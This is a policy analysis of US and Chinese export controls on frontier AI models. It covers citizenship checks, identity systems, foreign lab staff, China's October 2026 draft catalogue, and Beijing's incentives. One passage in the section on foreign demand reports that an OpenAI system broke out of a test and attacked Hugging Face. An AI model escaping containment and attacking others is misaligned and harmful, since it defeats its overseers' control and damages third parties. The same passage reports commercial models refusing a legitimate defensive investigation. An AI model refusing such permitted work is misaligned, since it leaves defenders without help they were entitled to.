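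Cloud platforms put another company between the provider and the user. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, and when the June order ended, Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on their platforms separately from its own. Suppose a hospital buys a transcription tool from a software firm, which gets the model through a cloud platform. The provider knows the platform and the platform knows the software firm, but only the hospital knows which nurse is using the tool. Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders* reported that OpenAI might limit its more permissive cyber models on third-party platforms because it can see less there about who is using them and why.

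A provider can pass the duty down this chain by contract. OpenAI already does something similar with location, warning that it may block customers who offer its services outside the countries it supports. But any company in the chain could fail to comply, and the provider would find out late, if at all. Small software firms would bear the heaviest burden relative to their size, and some would probably switch to an unrestricted model.

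### Keeping records, and Anthropic's new privacy policy

To defend itself in an investigation, a provider needs evidence of each check. US export rules generally require exporters to keep records for five years. But a store of passports and face scans is valuable to thieves and can expose the provider to legal penalties. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* noted that Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 for each violation involving biometric data. If a provider mishandled the scans of 100,000 people in Illinois, and each counted as one violation, it could owe at least $100 million. Keeping only the result, "citizen" or "not a citizen", would reduce that risk but leave the provider no evidence to review when someone disputed a decision.

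Anthropic published a new privacy policy on 8 June 2026, four days before the export order arrived, and put it into effect on 8 July. The timing and the wording both count against HSF Kramer's view that the policy was a response to the order. The clause on verification, as PPC Land quotes it, covers a picture of an identity document, details such as the document's number and the holder's birth date, facial photos or videos, and a template of the face's geometry. It does not list citizenship separately, although an image of a passport would reveal it.

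Anthropic announced its identity checks even earlier, in April. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, which compares two versions of the company's help page, shows that after the order Anthropic mainly changed the instructions for appeals. Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, said the checks applied to a "small subset of users" and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

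The policy would be a poor basis for a citizens-only rule in any case. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, the changes apply only to consumer accounts, not to business plans or the developer platform. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. PPC Land also reports that the technology lawyer Tanya Chib objects that European law treats consent as valid only if people can refuse without losing anything. If people who refused lost access to the model, a provider would need another legal basis for scanning Europeans' faces.

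### A worked example of errors

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has 10 million accounts, each held by a different person. Four million of the holders are citizens and 6 million are foreigners. The provider's checks wrongly admit 1% of the foreigners, or 60,000 people, and wrongly refuse 2% of the citizens, or 80,000 people.

By ordinary business standards this is a good check, since only about 60,000 of the 3.98 million people with access, or 1.5%, are foreigners. It seems much weaker to a government trying to keep a capability from a rival's intelligence service, because the rival may need only one working account. Foreigners with money, skill and a strong motive are also more likely to get through.

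The 80,000 citizens would have to appeal. If each appeal took an employee 15 minutes, the provider would need 20,000 hours of work, or about ten employees for a year, which a large company could easily afford. The provider could also loosen the check to refuse fewer citizens, but this would admit more foreigners.

Two other losses would be much larger than the errors. The provider would lose 5.94 million foreign users because the rule requires it to exclude them. If one citizen in ten had no suitable document or declined to send it, the provider would also exclude 400,000 citizens without checking their citizenship.

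### Identity systems in the United States, China and India

The government could confirm a person's citizenship to the provider, so the provider would not need to see a document. How well this would work depends on the country's existing identity system.

The United States has no national identity card and no single register of citizens that a private company can consult. Passport records cover only people who have applied for a passport, and states and localities register births. The federal government would have to build a checking service or leave each provider to inspect documents.

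China is much better prepared to check citizenship because its real-name registration rules require people to show identity documents to get a phone number, and online services commonly use that number to identify their users. A government online identity service, launched in July 2025, can also confirm who a user is without giving the platform the underlying documents. A Chinese phone number alone does not prove citizenship, since foreigners living in China can register one with a passport. But the state could use the registration records to distinguish a citizen's identity card from a foreign passport, then give the provider a yes or no. Chinese citizens who live abroad with foreign phone numbers would be harder to check, as would residents of Hong Kong and Macau, who carry different documents from mainlanders.

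India's Aadhaar system gives each enrolled person a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. It covers well over a billion people and would work very well for tying each person to one account. But foreigners who have lived in India for at least 182 days in the past year can also enrol, and the Aadhaar Act of 2016 states that the number is not proof of citizenship. An Indian passport is much better evidence, but only a small minority of Indians have one, so requiring it would exclude most of the people the rule was supposed to favour. The government could avoid this by linking Aadhaar to some other record of citizenship.

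Neither China nor India recognises dual citizenship. This makes their rules simpler in principle, because a citizen who has taken another nationality should no longer qualify. However, the person's old identity number may keep working until the authorities learn of the change.

### Foreign staff in AI laboratories

An AI company can check its employees much more easily than its customers, since it has the employees' immigration papers and controls their computers. Excluding employees would be a bigger problem than checking them.

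No good public count exists of foreign nationals at the leading American laboratories, and the available figures measure different groups:

| Group | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of H-1B visas (a temporary visa for skilled workers) in the US AI workforce | 4.3% | Economic Innovation Group |
| Full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at US universities who come from abroad | 70% | Economic Innovation Group |
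| US doctorates in AI-related fields that go to non-citizens | More than half | Lawfare |
| College-educated technology workers in Silicon Valley born outside the US | About 70% | Lawfare |

The estimate in Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* is too low to represent all foreign staff, because it covers only one type of visa and a workforce much broader than frontier research. The Silicon Valley figure from Lawfare is too high, because many people born abroad have become citizens. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reported that all 11 researchers Meta first named for its Superintelligence Lab were immigrants and that seven were born in China, but some of them may also have become citizens. The figures on doctorates are probably the best guide to the people a frontier laboratory hires, and they suggest that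 foreign nationals make up a large share of its younger researchers.

Excluding foreign staff would slow the work at once. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that, if the government applied the June order to every laboratory, developing frontier models might become illegal because so many foreigners work on them. This slightly overstates the problem, since a company could apply for licences or reassign people, but a laboratory that suddenly lost much of a research team could hardly continue as before. UBS's *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* mentioned reports that the order had locked out British and Canadian researchers in the United States, and warned that lasting limits would make foreign laboratories more attractive to such researchers.

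The exemption for permanent residents would help Indians and Chinese least, and they are probably the largest groups affected. Green cards are capped by country, and applicants from India and China wait longest. Brookings reported that 400,000 Indian applicants are unlikely to get one in their lifetimes. Many of the people affected trained in the United States, as did nearly four in five new H-1B holders working in AI. Chinese researchers also have a better alternative at home than they did a decade ago. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese companies and universities had caught up quickly in frontier research, so a researcher who leaves California for China can continue that work there.

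A laboratory could protect its secrets with less damage by using technology control plans, which Just Security recommends. These plans give most employees the access they need and isolate the few tasks that require a licence. Companies in other industries log who opens which files. An AI laboratory would also need to log employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs, because an unreleased model with few safeguards can produce controlled information on demand. Such a plan works if the law restricts particular information or particular countries. It would be of little use if the law barred every foreigner from the model itself, because the laboratory could no longer limit the restriction to a few tasks.

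### Why open weights escape a citizenship check

All of these checks work only if the provider can refuse a request. When people run their own copies of an open-weight model, the developer never receives their requests.

The developer could check passports on its download page, but any citizen who passed could then share fully working copies of the model with anyone. A licence could forbid use by foreigners, but the developer could not detect most violations and would have little chance of enforcing the terms abroad. It could still run a citizens-only service on its own computers, but other companies could offer the same model to everyone.

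This limits China and India more than the United States, because anyone can already download Kimi K3 and Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model. Either government could still stop its developers from publishing new models or new versions of existing ones, but it would have to act before release, and the developers would lose the foreign users and outside improvements that open weights attract.

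## What China's export rules restrict

In October 2026 China proposed export controls that would require developers to get a licence before publishing the weights of their most advanced models. Open releases would get that licence almost automatically, and foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and websites. The controls would apply when technology leaves China, regardless of a user's citizenship.

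### From the July talks to the October draft

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent about a month discussing with technology companies whether to restrict overseas access to the country's most advanced models. According to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) led the talks, and the companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the talks also covered unreleased models. Two weeks after the Reuters report, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also talking to chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

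Trivium China pointed out that Chinese regulators at the time had no standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could use it.

Officials had probably started work before the talks became public. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, dates the first work on the draft to the first half of 2026, possibly before the US order of 12 June. Its article *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) cites two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng who took part in the discussions. They recalled that the drafters kept adjusting the technical criteria for AI as the industry developed, and that many of the companies' suggestions ended up in the published version.

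The companies' influence may explain why the October draft is narrower than the July reports suggested. Those reports were about "access", which would ordinarily include using a model through an app, and the draft does not restrict that. Alternatively, the anonymous sources may have used the word loosely to mean downloads.

### Where the three-tier scheme came from

One idea circulating that July was a three-tier scheme in which basic tools would need only light registration and the most sensitive models would stay inside China. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* found no published regulation to support the talk of new limits, only reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The tiers therefore seem to have come from the scholars rather than the government, although officials may have discussed something similar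 in private.

The October draft also has levels of restriction, as it would ban some exports and require licences for others. But it would not keep a model inside China just for being very capable. With one possible exception in cybersecurity, it would ban the export of a large model because of its training data, and of an agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) because of the sensitive work it does.

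### What the draft would ban and what it would license

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published the draft on 16 October as Announcement No. 48. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) proposes to add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, China's list of technologies that companies may not export (prohibited) or may export only with a licence (restricted). Twenty-three concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26.

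An annex sets out the criteria for each technology. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applied the AI entries to existing Chinese models. The draft would prohibit the export of a large model that provides a service after training on China's "core data", and would restrict the export of one trained on "important data". Under China's data security law, core data bears on matters such as national security and vital parts of the economy, and important data is one level below it. The model's size makes no difference, so a small model that a ministry had trained on core data could not be exported, even if it performed far worse than free chatbots.

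For other large models, the draft would restrict the core technology if the model meets any one of these thresholds:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability ranks in the top ten worldwide.

The Biden administration used the first figure in its 2025 rule on model weights. But that rule relied on computing alone and would have missed some models that the Chinese draft covers.

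A rough calculation shows why. Researchers commonly estimate the operations needed for training as six times the number of parameters a model uses on each token (a word or part of a word), multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their parameters on any one token. Suppose a model has 2.5 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about

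6 × 10^11 × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is less than a fifth of the computing threshold. The model would still need a licence because of its size.

Rong counts three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but Rong places it in the global top ten, which would be enough for the draft rules to cover it. Chan (2026) noted in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that the draft names no models.

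The top-ten test is the oddest of the three because it depends on what other companies release. As developers build bigger models, the two fixed thresholds will apply to more of them, while the ranking can never apply to more than ten. A Chinese model could drop out of the top ten if OpenAI and Google each released a better one. It is also unclear whose ranking would count. Yuyuan Tantian presented the thresholds as a way to spare companies from guessing what regulators want, which is fair for the parameter count but not for the ranking.

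#### Agents, chips and computing clusters

The draft would restrict an agent technology if it meets any of several performance criteria. One covers planning software that can break a job into at least 20 linked steps, provided it divides the job correctly at least 80% of the time and completes at least 90% of the steps. Another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once, and another covers agents that can choose among at least 200 outside tools. High-performing agents would move from restricted to prohibited if their developers built them mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

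Rong thinks the office agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could meet these criteria. But the percentage of steps completed depends heavily on the test, and an agent that completes 90% of easy steps may complete half of hard ones.

A separate set of criteria covers fast decision-making in changing situations. A system is covered only if it meets all of them, including responding within 200 milliseconds and beating more than 90% of human players in standard games. This could affect game companies. Tencent can still sell a game abroad, for example, but it might need a licence to export the engine that plays the game at a professional level.

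The chip entries include fairly ordinary technology, such as designs for manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres or below. They cover the designs and the intellectual property, so a Chinese company could still sell finished chips to foreigners. The draft also covers several technologies used to connect and manage computing clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a buyer in the Gulf a complete data centre of that size along with the source code of its management software.

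#### Hacking tools

Two entries in the draft cover the ability that led to the US order. One would prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the other would restrict the export of AI-assisted technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

A single general-purpose model can do both. If MOFCOM applies the first entry only to tools built for attacks, it will have little effect on the main AI companies. If it applies the entry to any model with that ability, the strongest future Chinese models could become impossible to export, including as open weights. In its explanation, the ministry mentions the danger that terrorists or other hostile groups might obtain such technology, which would be a reason for the broader reading. It has also repeatedly supported open models, which would be a reason for the narrower one.

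### The registration duty already in force

Announcement No. 48 proposed additions to the catalogue, which were open for public comment until 15 November. It also introduced a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies, which took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force. Press coverage often confused the proposal with the registration requirement.

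A company must register before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

- transfers ownership of it abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- licenses it for use abroad;
- lets its owner or actual controller become a foreign entity;
- exports it in some other way for which MOFCOM has demanded registration.

The company has to identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value. It must also register any export already under way when the announcement appeared. The ministry leaves companies to judge whether their technology is on the list, according to CCTV News's transcript of its spokesperson's answers (央视新闻, 2026).

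The item on foreign ownership looks like a response to Manus, a Chinese agent developer. Rong recounts that Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government's investment review office ordered the parties to cancel the sale. Manus confirmed in August that the deal was over. With a registration duty, the government could have learned of such a deal before it closed, and perhaps of the earlier move to Singapore, if the technology met the criteria and the company had transferred ownership of it.

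Registration is much weaker than a licence requirement because the announcement requires companies to report an export but not to wait for approval. Until the final catalogue is issued, this applies even to technologies on the proposed banned list, although other Chinese laws might still block their export.

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then released technology openly and licensed it for use overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) pointed out that DeepSeek's models were already available abroad, so the company was not entering foreign markets for the first time. Yuyuan Tantian did not name any models, and it has an interest in calming foreign customers. Still, its report suggests that companies treat an open release as an export they must register, and that registering takes days rather than months.

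### When a final catalogue might appear

As of early December 2026, the ministries do not seem to have published a final catalogue. The additions were still a proposal when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) described them on 2 November, and the comment period ended less than two weeks later.

Two earlier revisions give some idea of the timetable. MOFCOM opened a draft for comment on 30 December 2022 with *关于《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》修订公开征求意见的通知* (2022). It issued the final text, *关于公布《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》的公告* (2023), on 21 December 2023, almost a year later. The next revision was quicker. MOFCOM proposed controls on battery cathode materials on 2 January 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, and the final version, MOFCOM's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the "Catalogue of Technologies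 Prohibited and Restricted* (2025), is dated 15 July.

At the same pace, the AI rules would become final between late April and early October 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only two cases. The government may move faster if it considers the rules urgent, but it has less reason to hurry because officials already learn from required registrations what is leaving the country.

The content could also change, since companies had a month to object to the details. The 2022 draft shortened the catalogue to 139 entries, deleting 32 and adding 7. Adding 40 entries to a list of about that length would be a large expansion.

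### Four cases under the draft

In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson told reporters that the central test for applying the rules to AI models that Chinese companies offer abroad is whether restricted technology moves out of China.

**A foreigner who uses a Chinese app.** A student in Delhi can ask Kimi K3 for help with an essay without anyone's permission, and Moonshot needs no licence, because the weights stay on the company's servers. The spokesperson said that websites, programming interfaces and online software also need no licence, and neither do small versions of a model that run on a user's own device. These assurances refer to restricted models. The spokesperson did not address hosted access to prohibited models, such as those trained on core data, but a company is unlikely to offer one to the foreign public.

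A German bank that wanted to run ERNIE 5.0, a restricted model, in its own data centre in Frankfurt would need Baidu to send it the weights, which are not public. For now, Baidu would only have to register, but under the final rules it would need a licence, which the ministry could refuse. The bank could get the same answers over the internet without any licence, but it would then be sending its customers' data to Baidu, which it presumably wanted to avoid. It could instead download and run Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

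**A Chinese firm that uses its own cloud abroad.** Alibaba copies the weights of a new, unpublished Qwen model to a data centre it owns in Singapore to give customers in the region faster answers. The rules apply because the weights have left China. But Alibaba keeps control of them, so the ministry regards the risk as manageable and would grant a licence automatically. It is less clear what would happen if Alibaba rented the computers from an American cloud company, because the spokesperson gave a firm's own cloud only as an example of manageable risk.

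**A new open-weight release.** Moonshot publishes a successor to Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters. The release would qualify for an automatic licence, even though it gives the technology to everyone in the world. The ministry calls this process, roughly translated, "file and export". Once released, the model counts as public technology and the rules no longer apply to it. A foreign firm that downloads it a month later needs no licence, and neither does a Chinese company that helps the firm install it, as long as the company adds no restricted technology of its own.

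The automatic licence therefore would not keep an ordinary open model in China. Under the draft, the government would get notice of each release before publication and, for now, license nearly all of them. Officials could later make the licence harder to get. A company could not get a licence for a prohibited technology, because it may not export that technology at all.

### Comparison with the US order

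| | US order, June 2026 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Release to a "foreign person" anywhere, or to any destination abroad | Transfer of a listed technology from inside China to outside |
| Object | Two named models from one company | Types of technology from any company, mostly with technical thresholds |
| Hosted access | Needed a licence | Exempt for restricted models |
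| Foreigners at home | Covered, except permanent residents and people with protected status | Not covered |

The draft and the June order would each require a licence to send unpublished weights abroad. They differ most clearly in how they treat people who work in the laboratories. The draft does not apply to an Indian engineer working on an unreleased model's weights at Alibaba's offices in Hangzhou, because nothing has left China. The June order, by contrast, covered an Indian engineer doing the same work in San Francisco on a temporary visa. If the engineer in Hangzhou emailed the weights to a colleague in Singapore, that would be an export under the draft, even if the colleague were a Chinese citizen.

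The Chinese side has stressed the contrast with American policy. Yuyuan Tantian argued that Washington sorts recipients by country and political bloc, while China sets objective technical standards that apply to all. That description of China's rules mostly fits the draft, but the ministry has promised easier terms for some exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed. A recipient's country can therefore matter, though a recipient's citizenship still does not.

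### Whether the Export Control Law could support a citizens-only rule

The October draft is based on China's Foreign Trade Law and its regulations on technology trade. The Export Control Law of 2020 comes much closer to a rule about nationality. It defines export control as covering both the transfer of controlled items out of China and the supply of controlled items by Chinese citizens and organisations to foreign organisations and individuals.

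That second part does not mention a border, so, read literally, it applies when a Chinese company gives a controlled item to an Indian engineer in Hangzhou, much as the US deemed export rule applies to foreign nationals in San Francisco. The definition also does not exempt permanent residents.

The law also covers services, so it probably gives a government more room to restrict hosted access than American law does. China could declare the service a controlled item, which would avoid the American dispute over whether a user of a hosted model receives any technology. A company that let a foreigner use its best model would then be supplying a controlled item to a foreign individual, even if the weights never moved.

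The government would have to take several steps first. Orrick's *China Issues Regulation on Export Control of Dual Use Items* (2024) explains that the law works mainly through control lists. MOFCOM may consult companies and trade associations before it adds an item. In urgent cases, the law allows temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years. Either way, MOFCOM would have to explain why a service it exempted in October 2026 had become a danger.

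When the ministries issued the export catalogue in 2023 and revised it in 2025, they added that technologies with both civilian and military uses come under export control. If the final AI catalogue keeps that sentence, MOFCOM could treat a powerful model as a dual-use technology and apply the stricter Export Control Law to it. The October assurances about apps and websites might then protect foreigners less than they seem to, because they concern only the catalogue.

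MOFCOM has already drafted broad rules under the 2020 law. In October 2025, MOFCOM's *公布对稀土相关技术实施出口管制的决定* (2025) defined exporters of technology for mining and processing rare earths to include every Chinese citizen and organisation, and everyone in China of any nationality. It also required a licence for uncontrolled goods, technology or services if the exporter knew they would substantially help rare earth production abroad. Beijing suspended the announcement a month later during a trade truce with the United States. The text is still useful evidence of how widely the ministry reads its powers, but the definition of "exporter" only determines who needs to ask for permission, and doesn't show that the ministry would treat a foreigner living in Beijing as a foreign destination.

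A citizens-only rule would also be difficult to apply to Chinese citizens abroad. It would let a Chinese student in London use the restricted model, but sending her the model's answers from a server in Hangzhou might count as a transfer out of China under the first part of the definition. MOFCOM would have to exempt citizens abroad or base the rule only on supply to foreigners. The June order left the same uncertainty about Americans overseas.

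Enforcement abroad is also uncertain. Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual Use Export Control Regulations* (2024) found that the regulations under the law did not settle how MOFCOM would use its power over conduct outside China. Fines under those regulations reach 5 million yuan, or about $700,000, which a company the size of Alibaba could easily pay. These weaknesses would matter less for a citizens-only rule than for most export controls, because the companies that run the leading Chinese models are in China, and the government can pressure them in many other ways.

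The law also allows China to retaliate with reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls in a way that harms China's security and interests. This is the most obvious legal basis for a matching rule, but it supports a narrower rule than the June order. China could use it to exclude Americans from its models, but would need some other justification to exclude Indians and Brazilians too.

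## What would move China towards or away from a citizens-only rule

Chinese developers have many foreign users, and the government has promised to share its AI with the world. Officials do worry about dangerous models and about losing technology, researchers and companies to foreigners, but most of these worries are reasons to control model weights or Chinese engineers, and only weak reasons to stop foreigners from using a chatbot.

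### How much foreigners use Chinese models

The best public figures come from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models through one interface. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the platform handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, 29 times as many as a year earlier. Six of the nine most popular models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion. The full Chinese share was probably higher, because the 53% doesn't include less popular models.

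American companies have switched quickly to Chinese models. In the first half of 2025, they used them for 4.5% of their tokens on OpenRouter, according to Quartz (2026). From early February 2026 the share stayed above 30% every week, and Fortune (2026) reported a record 58% in mid-July. The main reason is price. According to *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026), a million output tokens in June cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5.

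These figures cover only part of the market because, as Yicai Global notes, OpenRouter counts only the traffic that passes through it. They leave out a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's cloud, and a firm that runs DeepSeek on its own machines. The sample probably overstates the Chinese share, since a platform for comparing models attracts developers who care about price, while large companies often buy from one supplier.

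Chinese models also earn less than their traffic suggests. Programming accounts for more spending on OpenRouter than any other type of task. Claude Opus 5.5 received 22% of programming spending and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, received 10.1%, according to 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*.

### What developers earn and learn from foreigners

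When an American pays a hosting company to run a Chinese open-weight model, the developer receives nothing unless the model's licence requires a payment. Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026) reported that many users pay hosting companies such as Featherless, which keep the data in the United States.

Foreign revenue therefore comes mostly from hosted access. Before its shares began trading in Hong Kong in January 2026, MiniMax told investors that more than 70% of its revenue came from outside mainland China, much of it from consumer apps. A citizens-only rule would eliminate most of that income, while a licence requirement for weights would hardly affect it. But the sums are small for a government, since MiniMax's total revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was only about $53 million.

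Open weights also bring free technical work. Outside developers find faults, adapt models to other chips and write the software that runs them efficiently. Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had built more than 100,000 models from its Qwen family, but that number includes trivial variations and a lot of Chinese work, so it is weak evidence of how much foreigners contribute. A citizens-only rule would end most of the foreign work, because it would require keeping the weights secret.

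Some foreigners want the weights for reasons other than price. Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, gives an example from July. An OpenAI system had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

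### Xi's promises to other countries

China's president opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai ten days after the first reports that officials might limit foreign access. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also urged them to oppose stretching the idea of national security too far, presumably a criticism of the United States. If China reserved its best models for its own citizens, other governments could make the same complaint about China.

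The day before the speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training offer amounts to only about 1,000 places a year for the developing world. Access to cheap models, which a citizens-only rule would end, is probably worth more to most of these countries.

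In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Johanna Costigan argued that such offers matter most to leaders of countries without frontier laboratories, which is most of the world. Schaefer was more cautious in the same collection, noting that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had not been very successful and that she would want to see a wider range of members.

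China also gains politically when foreigners rely on its models. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi and explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The model avoided both questions but answered directly when asked to evaluate Donald Trump. Foreigners who use the unmodified model may be somewhat influenced by this censorship, although a developer with the weights can try to train it out.

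None of the promises commits China to sharing its newest or most capable models. It could publish last year's model, keep this year's at home and still say that it supports open source. Xi also said in the speech that AI must be "secure and controllable", which officials could use to justify new restrictions.

### Dangerous models and scarce chips

The strongest security argument for restriction concerns cyberattacks. HRIC's July report mentions Z.ai's claim that its model equals Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. The company has an interest in making that claim, and the British and American government tests of Kimi K3, another firm's model, found a wide gap in cybersecurity. But officials could worry about the next generation of Chinese models even if they don't believe the current ones have caught up.

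Schaefer considers open-weight models a bigger danger than hosted ones, because nobody can recall them. Criminals could use them to attack Chinese infrastructure or other countries, and foreigners might blame Beijing for the attacks abroad. These are good reasons to test a model before publication and perhaps to keep it closed, but weaker reasons for a citizens-only rule, which would leave the model available to Chinese criminals.

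Excluding foreigners from hosted access would make more sense if Beijing feared foreign intelligence services. An American agency could ask a strong Chinese model to look for flaws in Chinese software, and the provider might mistake it for an ordinary customer. But the agency presumably already has access to better American models. The case for excluding foreigners would be much stronger if China took the lead in cybersecurity.

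A shortage of computing power gives Chinese companies another reason to limit foreign use. When a student in Brazil uses a Chinese app, the developer has to supply the computing power, and a company that struggles to get chips may prefer to save them for training and for customers at home. HRIC cites a leaked memo from a DeepSeek investor meeting in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, admitted that the company buys large quantities of restricted chips. DeepSeek is also designing its own chip.

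But open weights relieve this shortage, because foreign users and hosting companies provide their own computers. A developer can also raise prices or limit requests without checking anyone's nationality, so scarce computing alone is unlikely to produce a citizens-only rule.

### Manus and the fear of foreign takeovers

Officials grew more afraid of losing technology after Meta bought the agent developer Manus on 29 December 2025. Manus's move to Singapore and the cancelled sale probably influenced the October draft. The company behind Manus, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. According to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), it laid off staff in China while becoming a Singapore company.

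Beijing's order to cancel the deal worked even though Manus was by then legally Singaporean and had an American owner. In June, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had separated the two companies' data and that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy Manus back. In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition, and gave them less than two weeks to save it. In September, TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that the original founders were running Manus independently again.

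Schaefer thinks the deal changed how Chinese regulators see technology. Until then they had hardly needed to stop advanced technology from leaving, because China had imported most of it. She expected them to give themselves more ways to refuse foreign deals, and the July talks went in that direction. According to Nusca's summary of the Reuters report in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026), officials also discussed limits on who may fund Chinese AI startups and whether to treat leaks of AI technology as national security offences.

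Beijing objected to an American company owning Manus, not to foreigners using it. Manus kept serving foreigners throughout the dispute, and users whose data it did not delete could keep using it as before.

### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

China also restricts foreign travel by some of the people who build its models. In May 2026, before the US order against Anthropic, ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that some AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Monitor's *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), a Slovenian report, said that by the end of September the limits also covered spouses and children, and that even a short private trip required permission from Beijing.

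Wider travel rules took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported that the rules let the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break technology export rules. Citizens who commit offences abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that the authorities can define such offences vaguely, and that only actual cases will show outsiders how far the rules reach.

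An engineer who sends an unpublished training method to a colleague abroad could therefore break the export rules and then lose the right to travel. The September rules also let China refuse entry to some foreigners. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, describes bans of one to five years on grounds such as giving false visa information or being on a Chinese sanctions list, but using a Chinese AI model isn't among the grounds.

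The travel limits are nationality rules, but they apply to China's own citizens because of what those citizens know, while a citizens-only rule would exclude foreigners because of what they might do with a model. Beijing can tighten the travel limits without losing foreign customers, but researchers who cannot attend conferences learn less from foreign colleagues, and Chinese scientists working in California may hesitate to come home if they might not be able to leave again.

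### What analysts expect

Schaefer expects both tighter control and continued openness. She thinks the government will test models before release and slow the publication of weights, but she calls foreign demand for cheap Chinese models a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. In July she guessed that Beijing would let foreigners use a new model online immediately but make them wait for its weights. The October draft came close to this by exempting hosted access and requiring a licence for weights, but the licence would be almost automatic.

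She also described how the policy could become stricter than intended. MOFCOM has been slow to grant licences for rare earths even when the top leadership, the buyer, the seller and the ministry all wanted a sale to go ahead. China's controls on sending data abroad caused delays for two and a half years because officials had no clear definition of safe data and did not want to approve something that turned out to be dangerous. The same could happen with AI models, since there is no agreed definition of a safe one. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered their releases quickly in October, but registering an export does not require an official to approve it.

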